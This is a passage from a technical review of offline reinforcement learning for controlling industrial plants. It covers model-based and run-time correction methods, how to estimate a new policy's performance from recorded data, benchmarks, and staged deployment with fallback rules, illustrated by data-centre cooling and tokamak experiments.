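- It ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the batch.

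Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY does not penalize a rollout that ends this way, and it uses the value function to estimate the return that would have followed. The recorded range still limits how far NEUBAY relies on its model, but the policy may go outside that range.

On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When rollouts were cut off earlier, at a level of disagreement that 10% of the batch exceeds, the average score on 12 data sets from simulated walking robots was 22.5, compared with 80.1 at the standard threshold. The values were also severely overestimated with the shorter rollouts.

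The best conservative method scored 83.6 on the same 12 data sets. On a second set of robot tasks, it was ahead by 73.3 to 64.7, and on maze navigation the best conservative method with a system model led by 64.9 to 28.8. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. How well it did depended strongly on the data:

| Data | Data sets | NEUBAY among the best |
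|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Records from a well-run plant belong in the last row because they show reasonable operation in a narrow range, where conservative methods still perform better. On one such data set, from a hopping robot, adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. But on average over the 12 walking-robot data sets, a weak penalty made almost no difference and the strongest reduced the score to 57.4. In the mazes, every penalty made results much worse.

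Averages also don't show how much training runs differ. On one data set from a two-legged robot, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 and the best earlier method 95.5, but their standard deviations were 23.0 and 0.4. An operator who can install only one policy might prefer the earlier method despite its lower average. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set in the true simulator, which a plant operator can't do.

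Much of the dispute depends on how much harm a failed trial does. Trying the unknown slot machine wastes a few plays at worst, and averaging over plausible models correctly weighs that loss against the possible gain. Trying an unknown option on a turbine is exploration, with all its risks. A reward that included the full loss from destroying the turbine would make the average more cautious, but only if the plausible models predicted the damage, and records of normal operation may contain no examples of it. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the controller can adapt while running, and suggest putting penalties back where safety is critical.

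### Correcting actions at run time

A penalty applied during training can't account for conditions that arise only once the policy is running on the plant, so several recent methods for chemical plants check or choose each action while the controller is running. They use the records to train a *critic*, a function that estimates how good an action is, and do no further learning on the plant.

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, use no policy network at all. Their critic Q̂ estimates the return if the controller takes one new action and the old way of operating then resumes. They fit it to the returns in the records, so it involves no maximum over unrecorded actions and overestimates can't build up from round to round. At each step, a search finds the action that maximises

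Q̂(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖².

The second term is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, as in MOOSE, and the third discourages large moves away from the previous action, a_prev.

HOFLON was tested on the simulated start-up of a reactor that makes a polymer. The controller has to bring the polymer concentration up to its target and keep the temperature near 350 K, although the reaction gives off heat and can run away. The records consisted of 100 start-ups under conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. These start-ups earned an average reward of 10,135, compared with 10,583 for a policy trained with Implicit Q-Learning and 13,044 for HOFLON. HOFLON also outperformed the best recorded start-up, because it can combine good actions from different runs. Each search took about a quarter of a second, well within the 30 minutes between actions.

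Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, later examined how much the autoencoder contributes. At one typical point of the start-up, the critic's estimate varied by 247 across the possible actions and the autoencoder's penalty by only 0.024. Still, 4 of 15 start-ups failed without the penalty, and none failed with it. The critic is built from decision trees, so its estimate is exactly the same for many neighbouring actions, and even a tiny penalty can determine which of them is chosen. Making the penalty 10,000 times stronger improved the worst run from 12,411 to 13,013, so the original weight, though it had produced good results, was far from the best choice.

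Chan and colleagues then replaced both the critic and the autoencoder with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for each action. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and grows with distance from them. The controller maximises

μ − κσ − λ₂‖a − a_prev‖²,

so κ sets how many standard deviations of caution to apply. An action with μ = 500 and σ = 10 scores 470 at κ = 3, and beats one with μ = 600 and σ = 80, which scores 360.

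With κ = 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. The controller raised the coolant temperature to the maximum of 400 K, although the records covered only 340 to 345 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. Far from the data, a Gaussian process of this kind predicts the average recorded return, which can be higher than its prediction for any familiar action. With κ = 3, all 15 start-ups succeeded, and the lowest reward was 13,398.

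The right κ depends on modelling details that the records don't determine. Chan and colleagues built a second Gaussian process that assumes a smoother relation between actions and returns and was fitted differently. Both predicted held-out records about equally well. The original worked at every κ they tried from 0.5 upwards, but the second needed κ = 3 to stay within the data after the start-up, and even then it settled 2 K from the target temperature. They chose κ = 3 using the same simulated conditions on which they report their results, so an engineer without a simulator would not have known which value was enough.

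A third approach keeps the trained policy and adjusts its actions. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, train a network ĉ(s, a) to predict how far the reactor will be from its targets. Before an action goes to the plant, they move it a small step in the direction that lowers this predicted cost:

a_new = a − step × ∇ₐĉ(s, a).

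A restriction on the network makes the cost a convex function of the action in any given state. The cost then has no local minimum higher than its lowest value, so a search that takes small downhill steps can't get stuck in one.

The restriction improved control but made the predictions worse, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network's predicted cost barely changed with the action, and for the coolant it often changed in the opposite direction. Records made under automatic control may contribute to this, because if the action largely follows from the state, a network can predict the cost well while almost ignoring the action.

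The correction helped weak policies most. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best. In the hardest task, the correction raised the score of a policy that imitated the records from 4.7 to 66.9, but that of a policy from Implicit Q-Learning only from 88.4 to 88.9. In the start-up task, the Implicit Q-Learning policy's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

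The correction that Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer has no term for distance from the records. Convexity guarantees a single minimum, but that minimum may be in the wrong place, so the correction could also push an action out of the recorded range.

All three methods have been tested only in simulation. In the Gaussian-process experiments, every run started from the same state and only the measurement noise varied. Chan and colleagues did not test changes in the reactor itself, such as a fouled cooling jacket, which would give even familiar actions different effects from those recorded.

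## Judging a controller before it runs on the plant

Researchers could count how many start-ups failed under each controller in the simulated reactor. Most plants have no simulator that accurate, so engineers have to use the batch to estimate how well a new policy would perform. In this task, called *offline policy evaluation*, they estimate J(π), the average return that a policy π would achieve on the plant, using only runs recorded under another policy, β.

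### Estimating a return from the records

The most direct method is to run the policy on a system model. Starting from N recorded states, the policy acts on the model for a fixed number of steps, and the estimate is the average discounted reward:

J(π) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ γᵗ r̂ₙₜ,

where r̂ₙₜ is the predicted reward at step t of rollout n. More rollouts average out the randomness but leave the model's errors in place. The estimate is least reliable if the policy also trained on this model, because training exploits the model's errors. In the earlier speed example, a million rollouts at full speed would still predict a cost of 48 instead of 350.

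*Fitted Q evaluation* needs no system model. It works like Neural Fitted Q-Iteration (NFQ), but the target for each recorded transition is

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

with the new policy's own action in place of the best one. Once the values have settled, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states gives the estimate. Dropping the maximum removes one source of overestimates, but the values still have to cover every action π takes, recorded or not. In the earlier boiler example, where the records contain only "low" and the network always values "off" 5 higher, a policy that keeps the boiler off would get an estimate of about −167 whether the factory stayed warm or froze.

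*Importance sampling* uses neither a model nor learned values. It reweights the recorded runs to resemble runs of the new policy. The weight of a run is

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ),

the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The estimate is the average of w × R over all recorded runs, where R is a run's return. It is correct on average if the probabilities are right and β sometimes takes every action that π might take.

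The drawback is that the estimate can vary enormously from one batch to the next. Suppose the old policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one reverses them. The common action then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the rare one has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The mean weight is 1, as it should be, but the mean squared weight is

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25.

Over ten steps this becomes 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by this figure gives the equivalent number of runs of the new policy, so 100,000 recorded runs provide less information than a single run of the new policy.

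The estimate from 100,000 runs would have a standard deviation of about 115 even if every run earned exactly −100 whatever the controller did, because very few recorded runs resemble those the new policy would produce. The new policy would choose its preferred action at least eight times out of ten in 68% of its runs, but that happens in only about 8 of the 100,000 recorded runs.

Importance sampling works better when runs are short and the two policies are similar. If the new policy used probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the mean squared weight over ten steps would be only 1.8, and the 100,000 runs would be equivalent to about 55,000 runs of the new policy. But over the 480 steps of a day on the heating network, even this small change would give a mean squared weight of about four trillion.

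The method doesn't work on data from an ordinary plant controller, because such a controller is deterministic. The same inputs always produce the same action, so β is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. If the new policy is also deterministic and differs from the old one somewhere in every run, all the weights are zero, and so is the estimate. On a plant where every reward is negative, an estimate of zero is better than any return a policy could achieve. No formula can fix this, because the batch contains no run that follows the new policy throughout.

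Adding random jitter to the old controller helps only a little. Suppose the jitter is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the new policy has the same jitter but shifts the output by d. The mean squared importance weight is then exp(d²/σ²) per step. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies it by 12 over ten steps, and a shift of two standard deviations multiplies it by 55 in a single step.

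If people chose the actions, engineers have to estimate β, and a hidden cause can bias the result. In the log of the factory with open doors, the boiler ran half the time. To evaluate a policy that always runs it, importance sampling gives those hours a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 0. The estimated temperature change is −1.4 °C per hour, but the true change is +1 °C per hour. Rollouts and fitted Q evaluation would have the same bias.

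*Doubly robust* estimates combine importance weights with learned values. Working backwards from the end of each run, they compute

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

where ρₜ is the weight of a single step, Q̂ the learned action value and V̂ its average over the new policy's actions. The average of D₀ over all runs is the estimate. The weights now multiply only the errors of the learned values. Suppose the −100 in the example arrives at the end of each run, there is no discounting, and the learned value is −98 throughout. The standard deviation then falls from 115 to 2.3.

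The method is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the weights or the learned values are right. If the old controller is deterministic, however, the weight is zero wherever the new policy acts differently, so the correction disappears and only the learned value remains.

A *high-confidence lower bound* is a figure that the true return should exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

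J(π) ≥ average of wR − w_max √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of runs and w_max the largest possible weight. For 100,000 runs of the new policy itself, w_max is 1 and the margin at 95% is 0.004. In the example with reversed probabilities, w_max is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the margin is about 4,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. More refined bounds, which use the observed variance or cap the largest weights, have smaller margins but still depend on the few runs that resemble the new policy. With a deterministic controller, the bound can drop below 0, which is true but useless.

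The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for hidden causes or changes in the plant. It applies only to a single policy chosen in advance. If an engineer computes separate bounds for 20 candidates and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one bound is too high.

### Can a model pick the best policy?

To choose between candidate policies, engineers only need to rank them correctly. An evaluation that overestimated every policy by 20 points would still identify the best one. Two Siemens papers, both co-written by Udluft and Runkler, reach conflicting conclusions about whether an evaluation can get even the ranking right.

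Hein and colleagues saved policy networks at 22 stages in each of ten training runs on the Industrial Benchmark. They compared each policy's predicted reward over 50 steps on their system model with its true average reward. Policies with higher predictions tended to do better, so they recommend selecting policies by predicted reward, as they did with NFQ.

*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that selecting a policy without access to the real system can hardly be much better than random, so Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler reported a low percentile of the performance of MOOSE's policies instead of picking one. Their paper cites a 2011 study of judging a policy without running it to show that reliable techniques are missing, while the other paper cites the same study to support selection.

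Differences in the training data could explain the disagreement. The model of Hein and colleagues learned from 100,000 random transitions, whereas records from a fixed controller sometimes provide no basis for ranking two candidates. For example, two models fit the shared records of plants A and B but rank the rule u = −1.8x and the gentler u = −0.3x in opposite orders. One ranks u = −1.8x lower because it predicts that this rule makes a deviation grow by half at every step.

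The data are probably not the whole explanation, though. One of the sixteen batches Swazinna and colleagues used was also completely random, and they make no exception for it. They argue that offline learning has no equivalent of a validation set, but they did not test selection on any batch. Yet MOOSE improves a policy by comparing predicted returns, so it also relies on models to distinguish better policies from worse ones, at least close to the data.

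The choice of candidates also matters. Hein and colleagues included some policies that had barely begun to learn, which are easy to tell from finished ones. The model probably helped least with the ten finished networks, whose true rewards differed by almost 10 points despite similar training errors.

Neither paper ranks the same finished policies using models fitted to batches with different amounts of random action, which would be a direct test. The evidence supports using a model to reject bad policies if the batch contains varied actions. It gives little reason to trust a model to choose between good policies, or to rank any policies when the model is fitted to records from one fixed controller.

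### Two benchmarks with realistic records

*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested both learning and selection on 51 data sets from simulated robots, stock trading, energy storage in buildings and the Industrial Benchmark. The recorded controllers earned about 25, 50 or 75% of an expert's return, and each data set contained 99 to 9,999 runs.

For most tasks, Qin and colleagues added noise to some of the controller's actions while recording them, so the records show worse performance than the controller achieves without noise. On one hopping robot, the controller scored 2,294 without noise and 1,551 with it. A new policy that scored 2,000 would beat the records but do worse than the controller it replaced. Qin and colleagues therefore argue for comparing new policies with the noise-free controller.

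By that standard, only one of the six learning methods, Conservative Q-Learning, was significantly better across all tasks. In half of the 306 combinations of method and data set, the learned policy did not even beat one that simply imitated the records. On the Industrial Benchmark, success depended heavily on how good the recorded controller already was:

| Recorded controller | Its return | Learned policies that beat it |
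|---|---|---|
| Low quality | −344,311 | 12 of 18 |
| Medium quality | −283,121 | 8 of 18 |
| High quality | −220,156 | 3 of 18 |

Beating the low-quality controller is not much of an achievement, since random actions earned −317,624.

These results are also optimistic, because Qin and colleagues chose each method's settings by running the policies in the true simulator. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, notes that this is common practice but instead selects policies by the average value their own critic gives them. This method needs only the records, though the critic's errors affect both the policy's training and its score.

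Qin and colleagues then tried selecting policies with fitted Q evaluation, using nine data sets from a two-legged robot. They scored the candidates from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The average candidate scored 0.43, but the one with the highest estimated value scored only 0.09 on average and fell below the average candidate on all nine data sets. Even the best of the top five scored 0.33. The rank correlation between estimated and true performance, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, averaged −0.005.

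The ranking as a whole was therefore no better than chance, and the top-ranked policies performed much worse than policies picked at random. A likely reason is that the policies with the highest estimates tend to be the most overestimated, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated actions. The test covered only one robot and one evaluation method, so it doesn't rule out better results with a good system model.

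Some of the same researchers released NeoRL-2 in 2025. Its seven data sets include difficulties such as delays, outside disturbances and limited data. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) lists results for nine earlier methods. Seven of them, including all four that use a system model, have a lower total score than the recorded data (426.2). The best earlier method scores 448.6 and PIQL scores 471.9. ACPO, Han and colleagues' method that adjusts its own constraint, has the highest total in these comparisons, 512.2.

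ACPO scores higher than the recorded data on six of the seven data sets. On the seventh, a running robot with safety limits, the recorded data score 73.6 and all eleven methods score lower. The comparison may also favor the new methods, because the recorded score can be lower than the old controller would score without noise.

### Learned models as test plants

Without a simulator, engineers can fit a model to real records and test candidates on it. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried this with data from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. They wanted to choose the learning rate for a program that predicts sensor readings. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a network. They fitted several models to a week of data and checked whether the learning rates ranked in the same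 order on each model as on later real data.

Two neural networks produced poor rankings of the learning rates. For most sensors, their rollouts tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps, perhaps because the networks had been trained only on one-step errors. *Nearest-neighbour* models did better. At each step, such a model finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and continues with what followed one of them, so it only produces states that were recorded. Its rollouts of membrane pressure still resembled the real signal over 30,000 steps, and the rankings were generally right. Coblin and colleagues fitted five versions of the model, each without a different fifth of the data, and gave each learning rate the worst of its five ranks.

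The program made predictions but took no actions, so this success may not carry over to ranking controllers. For an action nobody took, a nearest-neighbour model uses the results of the closest recorded action. In the heating example, "off" would get the results of "low", and the two would look equally good.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from a learned model. They trained 25 recurrent networks on about 18,000 past discharges of the DIII-D tokamak. They then replayed the recorded controls of 5,882 discharges on these networks and stored the predicted plasma states in place of the measured ones. Learning methods train policies on these synthetic records, and the same 25 networks then stand in for the plant when the policies are tested.

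In each of the four tasks, the policy has to keep one property of the plasma (rotation, density, temperature or pressure) close to a target from the core to the edge. The best method in each task trained on its own system model, but no method was best in all four. Because all methods get the same data and face the same test, the benchmark can show which ones learn well from records of a complicated system with several controls. It is much weaker evidence of how a policy would perform on the real machine.

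One reason is that the synthetic plasma is easier to predict than the real one. For the main component of each property, the table compares how much of the variation the reference model explains in real discharges with how much newly trained models explain in synthetic ones:

| Property | Reference model, real discharges | New models, synthetic discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 45% | 91% |
| Density | 46% | 85% |
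| Electron temperature | 58% | 88% |
| Pressure | 89% | 98% |

Bao and colleagues may have contributed to this by averaging random draws from all 25 networks at every step when they generated the data, which cuts the random part to about a fifth of what a single network would produce. Methods that train on a system model may also have an advantage because their models have the same design as the networks that stand in for the plant. Chen and Jiang's proof assumes that the candidate models include the true plant. The benchmark comes close to meeting this condition, but a real tokamak would not.

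A benchmark of this kind also scores policies as if any mistake it contains about cause and effect were true. If someone built one from the log of the factory with open doors, policies that left the boiler off would get the best scores, and no test within the benchmark could reveal the error.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on the rankings. They compared many of the same methods on the rotation task but trained them on data from real discharges or on models fitted to that data. They also tested the policies on a learned model, using three discharges similar to their planned experiment.

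Twelve methods appear in both comparisons, and their rankings are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.1). MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, was third in the benchmark and last of the twelve in the other study. MOBILE, which also penalises uncertainty, was last in the benchmark and third in the other study. The studies differ in training data, test discharges and tuning, any of which could explain the disagreement.

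Sonker and colleagues ran only one policy on the tokamak, the winner of their comparison. They had trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the learned model without any uncertainty penalty. They describe the results as promising, but one policy's success can't confirm how the others rank. The policy was also trained on the same set of networks later used to test it. Bao and colleagues caution that scores on their benchmark are no substitute for validation on the real device.

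### Choosing with a few real trials

If offline estimates can't separate the last few candidates, short trials on the plant might. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as dividing a fixed number of real steps between measuring several policies and training them further. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes straight-line forecasts of each policy's performance from the measurements and uses them to decide which policy to test or train next. It reports that this makes better use of a limited budget than committing to one policy or dividing the steps equally.

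A rough calculation shows how far a few trials go. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return from run to run, and d the true difference between two policies. An engineer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about

16σ² / d²

runs of each policy. With σ = 10, a difference of 10 points takes 16 runs of each, and a difference of 3 points takes nearly 180. On a column that takes 12 hours to settle, 32 runs of that length would take 16 days. Alternating the two controllers under similar load and weather can reduce the number, because less of the variation then comes from outside conditions.

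Only a few controllers can practically be tried on the real plant, and offline evaluation has to select them. A poor ranking can eliminate the good candidates before the trials begin. In the robot test by Qin and colleagues, even the best of the five policies that offline evaluation ranked highest was on average worse than one picked at random. Every trial carries the risks of exploration, and so does any further training on the plant.

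### Evidence to ask for

Before allowing a first run, an engineer should ask for:

1. The existing controller's score, without added noise, from the same evaluation. If the evaluation can't reproduce the return in the plant's logs, its figures for new controllers are not credible. This is only a minimum requirement, since models of plants A and B both pass it perfectly.
2. Results from a second model that is of a different type from the training model and fitted to different records.
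3. A test on past controllers. If a plant has had six controllers over the years, engineers can predict the return of each of the last five from records made before it started. They can then compare the predicted order with the real one. A perfect order of five has only a 1 in 120 chance of coming about by luck.
4. Every situation in which the new policy leaves the recorded range, how often this happens, and what the return would be if all of them went badly.
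5. A test with the signals the controller will receive in operation. Sonker and colleagues fitted their model to plasma profiles reconstructed after each discharge, but on the machine the policy had to use noisier real-time estimates. Shadow running, in which a controller computes actions without applying them, can reveal such a mismatch but can't show what the actions would do.
6. The number of policies and settings that the developers tried, the results of all training runs including the worst, and a final score from data that played no part in the selection.
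7. For any estimate based on importance sampling, the action probabilities, the mean weight and the equivalent number of runs. If the old controller was deterministic, the engineer should reject the estimate.
8. The predicted effects that no independent variation in the records supports, such as the result of switching off a boiler that has always been on. These predictions are assumptions until someone tests them on the plant.

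## First runs on the plant and limited tests for new data

Even after a new controller has passed every offline check, engineers normally hand over the plant in stages. The controller first computes actions that nobody applies, then advises the operators, then acts within narrow limits, which the engineers widen if all goes well. Few learned controllers reach these stages. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a working facility.

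### Before the controller acts

The first stage, shadow running, uses live readings without changing how the plant runs, so engineers can find practical problems that cleaned-up records can hide. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes many such problems from a project by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane to control two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. Some readings were missing, some sensors stuck or jumped, and some readings were in different units from the limits they had to stay within. The controller also had to choose an action within a minute of receiving new readings, although it scored up to 100,000 candidates each time.

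Shadow running can't show where the policy would take the plant, because the old controller is still in charge and keeps the plant in familiar conditions. Suppose a policy lowers a fan's speed by one percentage point every five minutes. If it controlled the fan, it would bring the speed from 80% to 68% within an hour. In shadow running the fan stays at 80%, so the log contains twelve proposals of 79%, each of which looks harmless.

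Engineers can also test whether the model behind a policy responds sensibly to actions. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often didn't respond to actions, because the existing controller never changed many of its settings. They therefore wrote tests that change one action at a recorded moment, such as a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5 °F, and compare the predicted change in energy use with the change that experts and past data suggest. The average error over these tests became their main criterion for deploying a new model, and they accepted larger errors in ordinary prediction to reduce it. Such tests catch only errors that contradict what engineers already know.

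In the next stage, the policy's proposals appear on the operators' screen as advice, and the operators decide whether to follow them. Their reasons for rejecting a proposal are worth recording, because they often involve something missing from the batch data, such as a pump that is due for repair. This stage also gives the first evidence of what the new actions do, but the evidence is biased if operators follow the advice mainly on quiet days. The plant can avoid this bias by showing advice only on randomly chosen days and comparing all of those days, whether or not operators followed the advice, with all the others.

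A performance figure for an advisory system needs a description of how it was measured. In 2016, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a neural network's recommendations. Jadhav and Liu (2026) note in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* that the claim later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

### Small steps with a way back

When the policy first acts, engineers can keep it close to the old controller:

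action = old action + (policy's action − old action, limited to ±δ).

If the old controller sets a fan to 80% and δ is 5, a policy output of 60% is raised to 75%. This limits the size of any surprise and tests the model just outside the records. In the earlier speed example, the records cover speeds from 40 to 50, and the fitted line predicts that going from 50 to 55 will lower the cost by 5, but the cost actually rises by 2.5. If single readings have a standard deviation of 5, about 16 independent readings at each speed are enough to expose the error without running at full speed, where the model is wrong by about 300.

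A small step can succeed where a larger one would fail. In BurnSim, humming dies down at every fuel level below 0.5 and grows at every level above it, so a safe move from 0.40 to 0.45 does not show that humming would grow at 0.55.

The limit also has to be relative to the old controller's action. A limit relative to the policy's own previous action restricts only the speed of change, so a policy that moves one point per step can cross the whole range in 100 steps. Limits on speed are still useful, and they may reduce performance only slightly. Jadhav and Liu studied the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, using a simulator they had calibrated with a year of measurements. They calculated possible energy savings of 30.1% without limits on how fast flow and temperature could change, and 27.8% with them.

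A *fallback rule* returns the plant to the old controller when something goes wrong. At the chiller plants, the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it violated a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it found no permitted action. The developers and Trane could also switch it off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and someone had to switch it on again by hand.

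Fallback to the old controller has to start early enough to keep the plant within its limits. Suppose a server room must stay below 25 °C, warms by 0.3 °C a minute when cooling falls short, and takes five minutes to respond to the old controller. With readings every five minutes, up to ten minutes can pass before the temperature stops rising, adding up to 3 °C. The old controller therefore has to take over at 22 °C.

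The hours in fallback should count towards the new controller's results. Otherwise, a controller that switches to fallback whenever conditions get difficult would look better than it is.

As a backup to the fallback rule, a plant needs a safety system with its own sensors and shutdown logic, which the learned controller can't change. Limits inside the policy can't replace this system. For example, the controller of Luo and colleagues discards any action that its model predicts will break a limit, so this protection fails when the model is wrong. The building's management system also checked each action and could alter it before passing it on. When a system alters an action, engineers should log the altered version. Otherwise, the next model will be trained as if the proposed action had caused the effects.

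If the safety system never intervenes during a trial, this shows only that the trial stayed within the system's limits. Engineers also can't use interventions as routine feedback, at least on a gas turbine, where every emergency shutdown ages the machine.

### Monitoring and retraining

Once the controller is running, engineers need to know when the plant leaves the conditions in the batch. An alarm can go off when a new state is too unfamiliar, as measured, for example, by an autoencoder's reconstruction error or the disagreement within an ensemble. If 0.1% of recorded states exceed the alarm's threshold, a controller with five-minute steps will raise a false alarm every three and a half days on average.

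This alarm can miss changes in the plant itself. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, and regain it at once after cleaning. The readings may all look familiar even though the same action now has a different effect. A second alarm should therefore compare the model's predictions with what happens next.

Maintenance can invalidate something useful the controller has learned. At one of the chiller plants, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, where the water temperature could not exceed 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and break the limit.

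Retraining helps the controller keep up with such changes. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data their controller had collected so far. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting new records every few months. Each retraining produces a new policy, which also needs to pass the earlier checks. With daily retraining, nobody can inspect every policy by hand, so automatic tests of how the model responds to actions become more important.

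If the new controller is also deterministic, though, retraining on its records gives the model little information about other actions. The savings at one of the chiller plants grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to more data, software fixes or cooler weather.

### Two cooling systems

Zhan and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that a controller trained on ordinary records can work. They used one to control two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, each with 10 or 11 cooling units. The records covered 20 months for Room A (about 180,000 entries) and 15 months for Room B (about 140,000). Every five minutes, the controller set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each unit under its control.

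Their method uses a learned model of the room, but not for rollouts. The model converts readings and actions into a compact form in which its predictions forwards and backwards in time have to agree. The method then learns action values in this form and trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖² − (disagreement between the two predictions),

where a is the recorded action. The second term keeps the policy near the records, and the third is meant to make it behave sensibly when it leaves them. On the plant, they also averaged the policy's latest output with the previous four to avoid abrupt movements.

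Zhan and colleagues first picked promising policies through offline evaluation and by inspecting their outputs without applying them. The data centre's operator then let them control only four units per room, later six, and finally all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers':

| Units under the learned controller | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
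| None (PID control) | 5–6 May | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| 4 | 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All | 30 October–1 November (B), 11–12 November (A) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

These are savings of 14 to 21%. If all 11 units in Room A had used equal amounts of energy and the other seven had not changed, the first four would have had to halve their consumption to save this much. That is possible because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan running 20% slower uses about half the power.

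The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads instead of assigning them at random, and they compared the autumn runs with two days in May. But energy use also fell clearly in both rooms between the days just before the controller took over all the units and the days just after. In another test, the learned controller ran four units in Room B for two weeks, and then PID control ran them for two weeks. The learned controller used less energy than PID control at every server load.

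The figures also cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly, which could shift work to the equipment that cools the water. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the pumps' speed or the water's temperature. This suggests that little work was shifted, but it is less direct evidence than measuring that equipment's energy use. In Room A, the 21% saving is about 5 kW, compared with 578 kW for the servers.

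The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without breaking a temperature limit. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of hours, so this record is still compatible with about one failure every four weeks. Running without failures in winter is also little evidence of how the controller would perform in a heatwave.

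Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare methods that were too risky to try in the data centre. They ran each method for six hours at each of three loads. Conservative Q-Learning and an older reinforcement learning method sometimes used less energy, but they let the air get too warm. The team's own method kept the air within the temperature limit throughout.

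Luo and colleagues used a stronger design to measure savings. For three months at each site, their controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Their controller saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other, even though Trane's rules had been improved beforehand. But it had learned mainly from its own actions on the plants, so these figures don't show how much a controller trained only on a fixed set of ordinary records could save.

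### Fusion, distillation and turbines

Sonker and colleagues trained a policy network for the DIII-D tokamak on 25 recurrent models fitted to about 18,000 past discharges. Only the finished network ran on the machine, as C code in its control system, and it did no further learning there. It controlled the power and torque of the heating beams, the gas supply and the microwave heating, and aimed to bring the plasma's rotation to a target at every point from the core to the edge.

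The reported test was a single discharge. The policy took over after 1.5 seconds, and the rotation target changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds. At the first change, the policy reduced the torque slightly and sharply increased the gas flow, and the rotation fell. The rotation generally followed the targets but with a steady offset. After the second change, the rotation near the core jumped for no known reason, then later moved back towards the target without any help from the policy. With one discharge and no comparison run, it is hard to tell how much of the movement the policy caused.

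The policy followed its targets noticeably better in a simulation of the same discharge than on the machine. Sonker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the noisier real-time estimates the policy received on the machine. The simulation also had no actuator delays. Some of the beams and microwave sources malfunctioned during the experimental session, and a controller on an industrial plant would also have to cope with equipment faults.

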